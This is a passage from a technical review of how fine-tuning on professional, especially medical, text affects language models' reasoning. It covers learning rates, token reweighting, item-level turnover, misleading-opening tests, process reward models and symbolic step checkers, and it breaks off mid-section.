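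The two problems could still share a cause. If a model gives both accounts of the drug a substantial probability, it might use one in step 2 and the other in step 4 of the same answer, as well as switching between samples. But once the model has written one account, it usually takes that text into consideration when it writes the rest. A test of separate samples doesn't measure how well it does this.

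*Thinking, Faithful and Stable* (2025) gives weak evidence that, within a chain of reasoning, less varied token choices go with more coherent logic. After RL, the average entropy of the model's token choices during reasoning fell from 0.431 to 0.405, and the researchers noticed fewer abrupt changes in logic. In one calculus problem, the original model set up the integral correctly but then made a wrong substitution, while the trained model solved it correctly. However, the fall in entropy is small, the observation about logic comes from reading examples, and RL could have improved the reasoning and the certainty separately.

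Much of the variation between samples is harmless. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that small models, including MedGemma, almost always worded their answers differently when asked the same question again. The meanings stayed close, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.97, but these scores, like ROSCOE's, can miss a contradiction.

### Fine-tuning often narrows the output

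Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often makes output less varied, contrary to the hypothesis's assumption. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) trained six models on general instructions and measured how much each model's answers to the same prompt overlapped in wording. Overlap increased in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 11.5 to 22.6 on short stories and from 12.2 to 44.5 on brief instructions, on a scale from 0 to 100. They think SFT neglects rare patterns in the training examples and also makes the model forget some of what it learned in pretraining.

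Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar effect on meaning. They studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. SFT on reasoning examples written by two other models removed 62% of the variety in its answers, averaged over 15 tasks. After further SFT on examples from more sources, the loss was 38%. Applying RL directly to the original model removed 7%.

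These figures cover final answers, because the researchers removed the reasoning before measuring. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) examined the reasoning itself in 100 chains for each school maths problem. The longer SFT continued, the more a small Gemma model's chains converged on a single sequence of calculations.

None of these experiments trained a model on professional text, and whether training makes output more or less varied can depend on the data. *InstructDiff* (2026) reports that entropy rose after training on reasoning examples and fell on general tasks. Medical training often includes long written reasoning, so it might make output more varied even though general instructions make it less varied. The scientific models' lower internal certainty is weak evidence for this possibility.

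A narrower range of answers can still contain contradictions. On questions about contested values, Olmo's reasoning model lost 78% of the variety in its answers, but Karouzos and colleagues found that pairs of answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed. It isn't clear whether the answers reflected several legitimate views or were simply inconsistent.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) suggests how a model can become more certain overall while its outputs still vary in meaning. After fine-tuning, the same increase in uncertainty about the next token was associated with almost three times as large a change in the variety of meanings as before. Fine-tuning may shift the model's uncertainty from wording towards content. Outputs that differ in content can all be correct, so this doesn't show that the fine-tuned model makes more mistakes.

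### Varied chains can help

Variety can improve accuracy when the software samples several chains and takes the most common answer. Suppose the ten-step chains above reach the right answer 60% of the time, and the rest all reach the same wrong one. With five independent chains, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Voting favors whichever answer is more common, so if the chains were right only 40% of the time, it would lower accuracy to about 32%.

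Karouzos and colleagues found that voting among 16 answers to each school maths problem raised the original Olmo model's accuracy by 24% but the reasoning model's by only 0.4%. The reasoning model was already right about 93% of the time, and its answers were so similar that extra samples added almost nothing. They also found that voting made every model less accurate on questions designed around popular misconceptions.

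Klypa and Cherednichenko found that keeping a model's output more varied during training can make it more likely that at least one of several attempts is right, but less likely that a given attempt is. With their modified training objective, a Qwen maths model solved 38.6% of the problems in one set at least once, compared with 30.9% after ordinary SFT. The average success rate per attempt fell slightly, from 15.1% to 14.7%. On easier school problems, the share solved at least once rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the success rate per attempt fell more, from 60.1% to 46.8%.

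Changing the prompt can produce varied reasoning chains without random sampling. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) did this with greedy decoding in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.6% of a set of competition problems from the original wording, and 72.4% when it combined five answers, most of them to questions the model had rewritten.

Voting improves the choice of answer but doesn't fix the reasoning chains, and it works best when answers are short enough that matching ones can be counted. Software can also use variety by having a verifier choose among sampled steps.

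### Losses without random sampling

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so random sampling can't cause a mistake. If a fine-tuned model still reasons worse than its base model under greedy decoding, training must have changed which tokens are most likely.

The hypothesis also implies that the loss should shrink quickly as the temperature falls. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, each step is a single choice between a sound continuation, with a probability of 95%, and an unsound one, with 5%. Halving the temperature squares the odds of a sound step, from 19:1 to 361:1. The chance that all ten steps are sound then rises from about 60% to 97%. Under greedy decoding, it would be 100%.

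MedGemma 4B doesn't fit this pattern. Its accuracy on PubMedQA dropped sharply at a temperature of 0.2, where sampling mostly picks the most probable tokens. Losses also occur under greedy decoding, so sampling may add to such losses but can't be the whole cause.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the effects of temperature from those of chance during training. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and Mistral 7B on two sets of about 14,600 general questions and answers. For each pairing of model and dataset, they trained five copies that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests.

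Compliance rose after fine-tuning in every case, even at a temperature of 0. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased average compliance further for the Llama copies but made no visible difference for Mistral. The seed sometimes mattered more than the temperature. In the most extreme case, Llama copies that differed only in seed complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. Results from repeated tests of a single copy also tended to vary more after fine-tuning.

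The experiment measured refusals, but its finding about chance also applies to reasoning. If a researcher trains one medical copy and it scores a few points below the general model, a copy trained with another seed might show no difference. Testing the same copy many times would not reveal this, because only the sampling changes between tests.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would train a general model on professional text with at least five seeds and compare every copy with the original. Specialists would first remove questions that are ambiguous or have several equally good answers. Three tests would then cover the three parts of the explanation:

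1. Give the original and fine-tuned models the same unfinished chains and sample the next step 50 times from each. Specialists who don't know which model wrote a step judge whether it is sound. If the explanation is right, the fine-tuned copies will produce more unsound steps, not just more varied ones.
2. Let the models write whole chains under greedy decoding and at several temperatures. Then lower the temperature of each fine-tuned copy until its average token entropy matches the original's, and raise the original's temperature until it matches the copy's. If variety causes the incoherence, the first change should remove most of it and the second should create it in the original model.
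3. Insert the same false step into chains from both models and let them continue. How often each model corrects the mistake shows whether fine-tuning makes bad steps more likely to carry forward.

The researchers would count contradictions within each chain separately from contradictions between samples. They would also report the length of each chain and the number of correct facts. If the fine-tuned copies are still less coherent under greedy decoding and at matched entropy, more varied output is not the main cause.

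Two more sets of model copies would help identify the cause. Training one set on an equal amount of ordinary text would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Training the other on the professional text mixed with ordinary examples would test whether the remedy that worked for the economics models also works for a profession, and whether the models still retain the new facts.

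## Which training choices cause or avoid the loss?

Some of the damage that seems to come from professional text may come from the settings of the training run. The best-studied setting is the learning rate, η. At each update, the software computes the gradient, the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

With a higher learning rate, the model needs fewer updates to learn the medical examples, but each update also makes larger changes to weights that other abilities depend on.

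### Lower learning rates

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned small general models on MedCalc, a clinical calculation dataset, at several learning rates. Each run made 20 passes through the data. They kept the copy with the best MedCalc score, as a hospital probably would, and then tested its general abilities in following detailed instructions, solving school maths problems and writing code.

Three models with 3 to 4 billion weights were fine-tuned at two learning rates. Increasing the rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ raised their average score on MedCalc, a medical task, from 53.4% to 55.8%, but lowered their average on the general tests from 69.2% to 38.1%. Many of the earlier studies that reported severe damage from domain fine-tuning used rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

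The best learning rate depends on the data. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight coding model on 395,000 maths problems, 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ was too low for the model to learn the maths well. Each update averaged over 128 examples instead of 16, which may be one reason the higher rate worked.

The measured loss also depends on the test. The higher learning rate did much less harm to scores on five sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge than to scores on maths and code. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the multiple-choice questions need only a short answer. A hospital that checked its new model with multiple-choice questions alone could miss most of the loss.

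None of these tests measures logical coherence directly. A fine-tuned model might fail a maths problem because one step contradicts another, because it makes an arithmetic error, or because it answers in the format it learned from MedCalc. But maths and code need many connected steps, so a fall of 31 points is at least a warning that coherence may have suffered.

### Why smaller steps should help

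Lin and colleagues explain the result by treating a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log p units of code, so text that the model predicts well has a short code. Suppose fine-tuning has to shorten the average code for medical text by an amount Δ. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the code for general text grows by at most

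k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is how far each update shifts the model's probabilities towards the medical text, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. A lower learning rate makes λ smaller, which shrinks the second term. The first term doesn't contain λ, so the theorem allows for some loss however low the learning rate is. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the loss, and lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

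A second theorem concerns hard tokens, meaning tokens to which the model gives a low probability. The largest step that keeps the general loss below a chosen tolerance is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens per example. In a hypothetical case where written explanations average 16 hard tokens and bare labels average one, the largest safe step for the explanations is a quarter of the one for the labels.

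This fits the experiments with shopping queries. Models trained only on the labels did about as well at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ as at 1 × 10⁻⁶, while models trained on written reasoning needed the lower rate. Choosing the learning rate carefully is therefore more important when training on long expert explanations than when training a simple classifier.

### Giving hard tokens less weight

Before any training on MedCalc, the models gave most tokens in the worked answers a probability close to 1. The low-probability tokens were often domain facts, such as the number in a conversion factor for drug doses. These tokens have the largest losses, so they strongly influence how the weights change.

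Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, reduces that influence. It gives each token a weight that depends on its current probability pₜ:

wₜ = max(pₜ^(1/τ), 0.01)

Training then minimises the weighted average loss over the N tokens in a batch:

(1/N) Σₜ wₜ (−log pₜ)

The number τ sets how sharply the weights fall for hard tokens. The software resets τ for every batch to the median of the examples' average losses. The software also treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, because otherwise training could sometimes lower the loss by making a hard token even less likely.

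If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, their ordinary losses are 0.105 and 3.00, so the hard token counts about 28 times as much. With τ set to 1, TALR reduces these losses to 0.095 and 0.150, and the hard token counts only about 1.6 times as much. As the model learns the hard token, that token's probability and weight both rise.

The table compares TALR with other ways of protecting general ability. The figures are average percentages for the same three models.

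| Method | MedCalc, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | General, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original weights | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| FLOW, which gives easy examples more weight | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
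| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

At the higher learning rate, TALR saved 12 points of general ability and lowered the MedCalc score by less than two points. But ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored 19 points higher on the general tests than TALR at the higher rate, and almost as high on MedCalc. Lowering the learning rate is also simpler, so it makes sense to try that first.

The LoRA results are poor evidence against LoRA. Gemma's general score with LoRA was 12.41% at both learning rates, which looks more like a fault in the output format or the test than gradual forgetting. The two Qwen models kept most of their general ability but learned little about clinical calculations, so they probably needed a higher learning rate.

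The effect of τ in TALR is also hard to explain. Qwen3-4B scored 21.7% on MedCalc at the higher learning rate with τ fixed at 1, and 58.3% when τ followed the median loss. Lin and colleagues think the fixed value made the weights of hard tokens too small. But a τ below 1 would make those weights even smaller, so their explanation works only if the median loss was above 1, which would be surprising when most tokens are so easy.

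A more general problem with weighting tokens by their probability is that hard reasoning steps and noise can both have low probability, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of these methods. Some of the methods they describe do the opposite of TALR and train only on the tokens with the highest loss. In professional text, a hard token may be the fact that the hospital wants the model to learn. This may be why TALR scored three points below ordinary SFT on MedCalc at the lower rate.

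### What an average score hides

A fine-tuned model can score nearly the same as its original and still answer many questions differently. Agha and Anwar (2026) measured this in *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, using a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights. They made five medical versions of it with LoRA. Using greedy decoding, the original and all five versions answered the same 2,450 questions from MedXpertQA, a difficult medical test with ten options per question.

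The parent model scored 43.76%. Version A, which was trained on short reasoning with some sources repeated up to eight times, scored 26.90%. The other four versions came within 2.41 points of the parent, but none exceeded its score.

| Version | Training examples | Accuracy (%) | Retention (%) | Turnover (%) | Median response, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | | 43.76 | | | 3,103 |
| A | Short reasoning, some sources repeated | 26.90 | 47.2 | 29.3 | 702 |
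| B | 74% the parent's own long, correct solutions; 26% clinical cases | 41.67 | 79.9 | 15.6 | 3,698 |
| C | As B, but in equal parts | 41.35 | 79.7 | 15.4 | 3,754 |
| D | As B, with the LoRA changes scaled up fourfold | 42.20 | 77.4 | 18.2 | 4,058 |
| E | Short reasoning by experts, no extra repetition | 41.67 | 80.3 | 15.1 | 2,439 |

Retention is the share of the parent's correct answers that the fine-tuned version also gets right. Turnover is the share of all questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The parent answered 1,072 questions correctly. Version B got 216 of those wrong, but it got 165 others right that the parent had missed. So

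retention = (1,072 − 216) / 1,072 = 79.9%

turnover = (216 + 165) / 2,450 = 15.6%

change in accuracy = (165 − 216) / 2,450 = −2.1 percentage points

The change in accuracy is small because most of the gains and losses cancel out. A doctor who had learned which kinds of questions to trust the parent model to answer would have to learn this again for version B.

Some of the turnover comes from a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Version D reached the limit on 18.0% of questions and the parent on 5.4%, and a response that is cut off often lacks a proper answer. Without the questions where either model reached the limit, turnover for versions B to E was still 12.8% to 14.5%.

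Turnover doesn't show that a model has forgotten one set of facts and learned another. With ten options, a random guess is right 10% of the time, and the five versions correctly answered between 11.1% and 14.8% of the questions the parent got wrong. Many of the gains could therefore be lucky guesses, and some of the losses could be questions the parent had guessed correctly. Even under greedy decoding, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the choice between two almost equally likely options.

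Agha and Anwar also compared results using MedXpertQA's own labels, which divide the questions into reasoning and understanding. All five versions retained a smaller share of the parent's correct answers on reasoning questions than on understanding questions, with gaps of 0.8 to 8.5 points. This is consistent with the suspected trade-off, but none of the gaps was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and all except version A's were small.

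Besides its low accuracy, version A marked its final answer in the expected way in only 12% of responses, against 97% for the parent, and it chose the first option more often. Two clinicians checked 50 of its unmarked responses and agreed with the scoring software every time, so the low score seems real. Yet versions A and B both scored 84.4% on 500 questions from MedQA, an easier set, so an easy test can miss a great deal of damage.

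### Why one run of each isn't enough

Versions A and E were both trained on short reasoning, but E lost only two points, so short reasoning alone doesn't have to cause a collapse. Repeating some sources could have caused A's collapse. The reasoning used to train A and E also came from different places, and this could matter more than the length or the repetition.

Versions C and D each change only one thing about B. Their accuracies differ from B's by 0.3 and 0.5 points, but a new random seed might produce differences as large. Agha and Anwar trained each version only once, so their results can't separate the effect of each change from that of the seed. Their significance tests account for variation from the choice of questions, but not for variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues' refusal experiments show how much the seed can matter.

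The researchers had also seen MedXpertQA results for the earlier versions when they designed the later ones, so the test partly guided development. To find the cause, they recommend keeping the content and amount of training text the same, varying only the length and weight of the reasoning, and repeating each combination with several seeds.

Other research doesn't settle the question of length either. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning examples produced better models, and one in which accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. In that study, the best length was longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models. Agha and Anwar's versions B and E had identical accuracy, although B's median response was about 50% longer.

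### Reasoning-heavy training data

Changing the training data can make a large difference even when other settings stay the same. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different medical datasets at the same learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶). They scored questions that mainly need recall separately from those that need several steps of reasoning.

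PubMedBERT, a small model for biomedical text, divided the questions after being trained on the MedXpertQA labels. It matched the MedXpertQA labels on 81 of 100 new questions, and a medical expert matched 79. A simpler program that only counted words matched 72, so the division partly separates long questions from short ones.

Of the 12,609 questions in 11 medical tests, 32.8% counted as reasoning-heavy. The share was 65.4% in MedQA, 8.5% in MedMCQA and 4.2% in PubMedQA. A rise in average accuracy on MedMCQA or PubMedQA could therefore come almost entirely from better recall.

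The table gives the accuracy of several versions of the Llama model. The last column is from a separate test, the misleading opening.

| Training | Knowledge-heavy (%) | Reasoning-heavy (%) | All (%) | All, misleading opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answering directly | 48.4 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 29.3 |
| None, prompted to reason first | 56.9 | 40.7 | 51.6 | not reported |
| SFT on MedReason | 54.9 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 24.4 |
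| SFT on m23k | 60.5 | 47.1 | 56.1 | 45.3 |
| SFT on m23k, with misleading openings | 60.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 | 53.8 |
| SFT on m23k, then RL | 63.6 | 49.0 | 58.8 | 47.2 |
| BioMed-R1-8B | 63.3 | 49.2 | 58.6 | 56.4 |

GPT-4o generated the reasoning in the MedReason dataset, guided by a knowledge graph, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the longer reasoning in m23k. Compared with the model before SFT, when it reasons before answering, SFT on m23k added 3.6 points on knowledge-heavy questions and 6.4 on reasoning-heavy ones. The larger gain on reasoning is the opposite of the suspected trade-off, at least for accuracy. SFT on MedReason lost 2.0 points on knowledge and gained 0.5 on reasoning.

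m23k's success depended on its written reasoning. A model trained only on the answers to the same questions scored 38.3% on reasoning-heavy questions, almost nine points lower than the one trained with the reasoning. With MedReason, the model trained only on the answers scored three points higher. Written reasoning evidently helps only if it is good, although the two datasets also contain different questions.

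Lin and colleagues' small models lost much of their general ability at the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶. The Llama copies were given almost entirely medical tests, so a similar loss might not show up in their results.

### The misleading-opening test

This test measures whether a model can recover from a mistake already in its reasoning chain. The researchers write the first sentences of the model's response, giving a wrong answer as a first guess that needs checking, and then let the model continue. They do this with three wordings and average the results.

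The copy trained on MedReason fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that when models failed, they often just repeated the planted answer. This happened in 86% of failures for MedReason and 68% for m23k.

When tested on how easily it could be misled, the Llama model trained on MedReason fell by 26 points, compared with 22 for the untrained model. The 22-point drop is measured from the 51.6% the untrained model scores when it reasons step by step, as the test seems to have asked it to do. Measuring from the 44.4% it scores when answering directly gives a drop of only 15 points, which makes the effect of MedReason training look larger. The copy trained on m23k fell by only 11 points, so medical SFT can also make a model harder to mislead.

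Most models lost a larger share of their accuracy on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones. Their reasoning didn't necessarily become incoherent, because a model can argue consistently for the planted guess. The test is better evidence of whether a model corrects its errors.

### How BioMed-R1 was trained

Thapa and colleagues used these results to train a new model, BioMed-R1, in two stages:

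1. **SFT on m23k.** They put a misleading opening in front of the worked reasoning in about a quarter of the examples, so the model learned to go on to the right answer anyway.
2. **RL on 7,627 difficult questions.** Their classifier had picked these out as reasoning-heavy, and two general models had each answered them correctly no more than half the time.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 58.6% normally and 56.4% with a misleading opening. Nearly all of the improvement in recovery came from the first stage, SFT with the misleading examples, which cut the relative fall in accuracy from 19.3% to 4.9%. RL after ordinary SFT left the fall at 19.8%. RL contributed more to normal accuracy. It also made responses shorter, which fits the slight rise in Information Gain after RL in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*.

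RL did help another model recover part of the loss. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model also built on Llama, fell from 51.9% to 32.6% after SFT alone, but only from 52.9% to 45.2% after SFT and RL.

It isn't clear that the RL questions had to be reasoning-heavy. Accuracy after RL was 58.8% with the reasoning-heavy set, 58.1% with equally difficult questions chosen at random, and 58.2% with knowledge-heavy ones. The choice of test questions alone gives scores like these a margin of error of nearly one point. Adding the reasoning-heavy questions by SFT instead of RL raised accuracy on such questions from 47.1% to 49.1%, but accuracy with a misleading opening fell from 45.3% to 41.5%. RL without SFT reached only 54.3%.

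The improvement in recovery may be narrower than it looks. The openings in the training examples resemble those in the test, and both always contain a wrong answer, so a model could do well by learning to reject whatever it seems to have guessed first. Planting the correct answer in half of the cases would show whether the model checks the answer.

A larger version, BioMed-R1-32B, scored 64.4% normally and 61.3% with a misleading opening. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, with more than twice as many weights, scored 66.3% and 60.2%. The two models started from different base models, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the training added at this size.

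### When fine-tuning changes the format

A model can also lose the ability to explain itself because it has learned to give very short answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of their datasets required answers that were either a single letter or a yes or no. Accuracy on these tasks rose, which would have encouraged a developer to continue training. But when the researchers asked open-ended questions about safety, some of the models replied with a single letter or word.

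Meaningless replies also misled an automatic judge. After Qwen3-4B was trained on single-letter answers to science questions, the judge marked 48.7% of its replies to the safety questions as harmful, up from 27.0%, although many of them were gibberish. The researchers detected the problem from the replies' high perplexity under GPT-2, an old language model. That method can find gibberish, but it would miss a fluent explanation whose steps contradict each other.

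Lin and colleagues found that training on shopping labels alone left general ability largely intact even at a higher learning rate, which seems to conflict with the previous result. The two experiments used different data, tests and training methods, so both results can be right. Testing a professional model's open-ended explanations directly would be safest.

Merging separately trained adapters, the small sets of weights that LoRA adds to a model, can change the format in the other direction. Zou (2026), in *When Domain Pretraining Interferes with Instruction Alignment*, trained one adapter on medical text and another on medical questions and answers, both for the same 14-billion-weight model. The merged model computes with

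W + 0.3 B₁A₁ + 0.7 B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ is the change from the medical text and B₂A₂ is the change from the questions and answers.

With the question-and-answer adapter alone, the model scored 17.84 on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. The merged model scored 6.50, but its average accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 78%, and its accuracy on MedQA rose from 66.4% to 68.1%.

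The merged model had started to write out its reasoning again, although the prompt template was meant to prevent this. The reference answers contained no reasoning, so the extra text lowered the model's BLEU-4 score. The low score is not evidence that the model reasoned less coherently. The medical text may not have caused the reasoning to return, because merging also cut the question-and-answer adapter to 70% of its strength, and that alone could have had this effect.

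Zou also warns that simple mistakes, such as loading the wrong adapter, can lead developers to attribute one model's results to another. Comparing the merged weights with the formula catches this before testing.

### Settings the evidence supports

Good evidence supports starting full fine-tuning at a learning rate of about 1 × 10⁻⁶ for models of up to 8 billion weights, and trying a few rates on either side. Results on a domain test and on general tasks that need long answers should decide which rate to use. TALR is worth trying if the model learns the domain well enough only at a higher rate, but Lin and colleagues compared it with the alternatives only on models of 3 to 4 billion weights.

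If professionals are going to read the model's explanations, the training examples should contain good written reasoning. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Thapa and colleagues' results also support SFT followed by RL on difficult questions. A developer could also mix in ordinary examples, which restored consistency in the economics models, though no experiment in this section tested this on medical data.

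There is much less evidence about larger models. After one pass of LoRA training, mostly on its parent's own correct solutions, a model with 27 billion weights scored about two points below the parent on MedXpertQA. A hospital considering such a model should compare it with the parent question by question, and have specialists read the reasoning where the two disagree. BioMed-R1-32B shows that the two-stage method can produce a strong model at 32 billion weights, but it doesn't show whether a lower learning rate or different data would have worked better.

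## Does checking each step repair the reasoning?

Developers can also address incoherent reasoning with a verifier, a program or second model that checks each step of a chain. During training, the verifier's scores can serve as a reward, so the model learns to write steps that pass. When the model is answering a question, developers can use the same scores to filter out chains with bad steps, or to guide the model by replacing a bad step before the model builds on it. Guidance more directly addresses errors that grow over many steps. But filtering and guidance don't change the model's weights, so without the verifier the model reasons as badly as before.

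### How a process reward model works

Most verifiers are language models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes outcome reward models, which score only the final answer, from process reward models, which score each step given the question and the earlier steps. An outcome reward model would probably pass the specialised warfarin chain because its answer was acceptable, but a process reward model has a chance of catching step 4. Some process reward models, including one in *ScalePRM* (2025), write a short explanation before each verdict.

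Training a process reward model requires a label for every step. People can label the steps, as they did for PRM800K, a large collection of maths solutions. It is cheaper to have a model finish the problem several times from a given step and use the share of correct answers as the label. But that share measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether it follows from the earlier steps. If eight of ten continuations from step 4 of the warfarin chain still recommended a lower dose, step 4 would be labelled 0.8 even though it contradicts step 2.

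In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check reasoning steps using 6,870 medical questions, each with one correct chain of reasoning and one containing deliberate errors. At the end of each step, the model assigns probabilities to a plus sign, which marks the step as correct, and a minus sign, which marks it as faulty. The training loss counts only these signs, so the model learns to judge steps rather than write them.

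The software then combines the step scores v₁ to vₙ into one score for the chain. It can multiply them, take the lowest or take the average. In the invented scores below, each sound step gets 0.90 and the false step 4 gets 0.20.

| Chain | Product | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warfarin chain, 3 steps | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specialised warfarin chain, 5 steps | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
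| A chain of 10 sound steps | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging the step scores partly hides a false step, while multiplying them penalises a long chain even if every step is correct. *MAPLE* (2026), a medical method, uses the lowest score, on the grounds that one wrong step can invalidate a clinical conclusion. It samples several chains for each question, uses the verifier's scores to choose a provisional answer, and trains the model on the result while the model is in use.

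*FaithMed* rewards individual steps during training, using criteria that follow the stages of evidence-based medicine. A judge scores a search on how well it acquires evidence, and a step that follows a successful search on how well it appraises and applies what the search found. The reward depends on how a step compares with other steps the model wrote in similar situations. Step rewards give the model more information than a reward for the final answer, but they also reinforce any bad step that the judge wrongly approves.

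### Checking steps with formal logic

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, translated ordinary reasoning chains into formal logic and checked the steps with software that can prove or disprove a statement. The software disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains that reached the right answer and 52.4% in chains that reached a wrong one. In one puzzle, Alice scored higher than Bob and Charlie, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. The chain concluded that Diana scored higher than Bob, which the clues leave open. Some of the disproved steps may have been sound but mistranslated.

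The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B to write a short program after a piece of reasoning, run it, and read the output before continuing. For the training examples, one model wrote solutions, and another added programs and predicted their outputs. The researchers ran each program and kept it if the output matched the prediction. If the two differed only trivially, a model rewrote the reasoning to fit the actual output, and if they differed more than that, the researchers discarded the program.

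For comparison, they trained other copies on the same problems without the programs. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Training | Average of six tests | MATH500, competition maths | GPQA Diamond, graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 30.0 | 60.2 | 29.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 36.3 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
| SFT with programs | 49.8 | 77.2 | 32.3 |
| Ordinary SFT, then RL | 37.0 | 54.4 | 30.3 |
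| SFT with programs, then RL | 51.9 | 78.6 | 35.4 |

Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on competition maths and graduate science, while SFT with programs raised it on both. The reported 10.4% improvement over the best earlier method is relative, and equals 4.9 percentage points over a model that reasons only in words. The lead was 2.5 points over SimpleTIR, a model that runs code to do calculations and averaged 49.4%.

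Checking the logic probably accounts for only part of the gain. The programs also do arithmetic, which the copies trained without them had to do in words. Cao and colleagues first required a formal check after every piece of reasoning, but the model then avoided direct calculation and did worse at maths. In the final version, the model can calculate freely and use formal checks where they help. The RL reward covers the format, tool use and the final answer, but not whether each step was proved.

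### SymStep

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's reasoning one small claim at a time. In a typical puzzle, three people each have a different pet and a different job, and the model must work out who has what. The model writes a claim, such as "Alice, pet, cat". A program keeps a table of the remaining possibilities, so it crosses the cat off for everyone else and fills in any cell with only one option left. If a claim conflicts with the table, the program returns an explanation and the model tries again. A second version also gives a hint after each accepted claim, naming the undecided cell with the fewest options.

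The table gives the percentage of problems that Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, solved.

| Task | Problems | Ordinary reasoning chain | SymStep | SymStep with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own grid puzzles | 14 | 0 | 86 | 100 |
| ZebraLogicBench grid puzzles | 35 | 0 | 80 | 97 |
| Scheduling | 6 | 0 | 83 | 67 |
| Law school admission test | 15 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Financial calculations | 6 | 83 | 100 | 100 |

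Haiku's zeros on ZebraLogicBench are hard to believe, because it failed even the puzzles with only two houses. Usmanova and colleagues say they can't trust the comparison figures for Claude Sonnet, a larger model, until the software that reads the answers is corrected. A similar fault could have affected Haiku's scores. On the law school problems, Haiku scored 100% even when it answered without writing any reasoning, and its gain on the financial calculations was a single problem.

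Hints contributed more to the success than checking did. On six of the grid puzzles, each run three times, the model succeeded in every run with hints alone and in 72% of runs with checking alone. It rarely contradicted itself in these runs, but without a hint it sometimes repeated itself without making progress. The program still kept its table when it gave only hints, so it was doing much of the deduction.

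SymStep guarantees that an accepted claim is consistent with the earlier ones, but not that it follows from them or is true. In the warfarin chain, the program could record in step 2 that sulfamethoxazole slows warfarin clearance and then reject step 4, which states the opposite. But if the false claim came first, the program would accept it and reject the true one.

### Guiding the model while it answers

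Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, combine a process reward model with voting. For each possible next step, the verifier estimates V, the probability that the step is correct, and a second model estimates Q, the probability that the chain will reach the right answer from there. The method then works as follows:

1. The model proposes a next step.
2. The software accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α, where α sets how much to trust the verifiers.
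3. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of the five at random, strongly favouring those with high scores.
4. After completing five chains in this way, it takes the most common answer.

Q is there because a correct step can be useless. In one problem about a sequence of numbers, a search that used only V kept calculating further terms, each with a score of 1.000, and never began the proof.

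The researchers tested the method using a maths model with 1.5 billion weights and a verifier with 7 billion. They used two sets of maths problems and one set each of science, common-sense and logic questions. The last column gives the estimated computation for one maths problem, in trillions of arithmetic operations. Beam search, one of the alternatives, keeps only the highest-scoring partial chains at each step.

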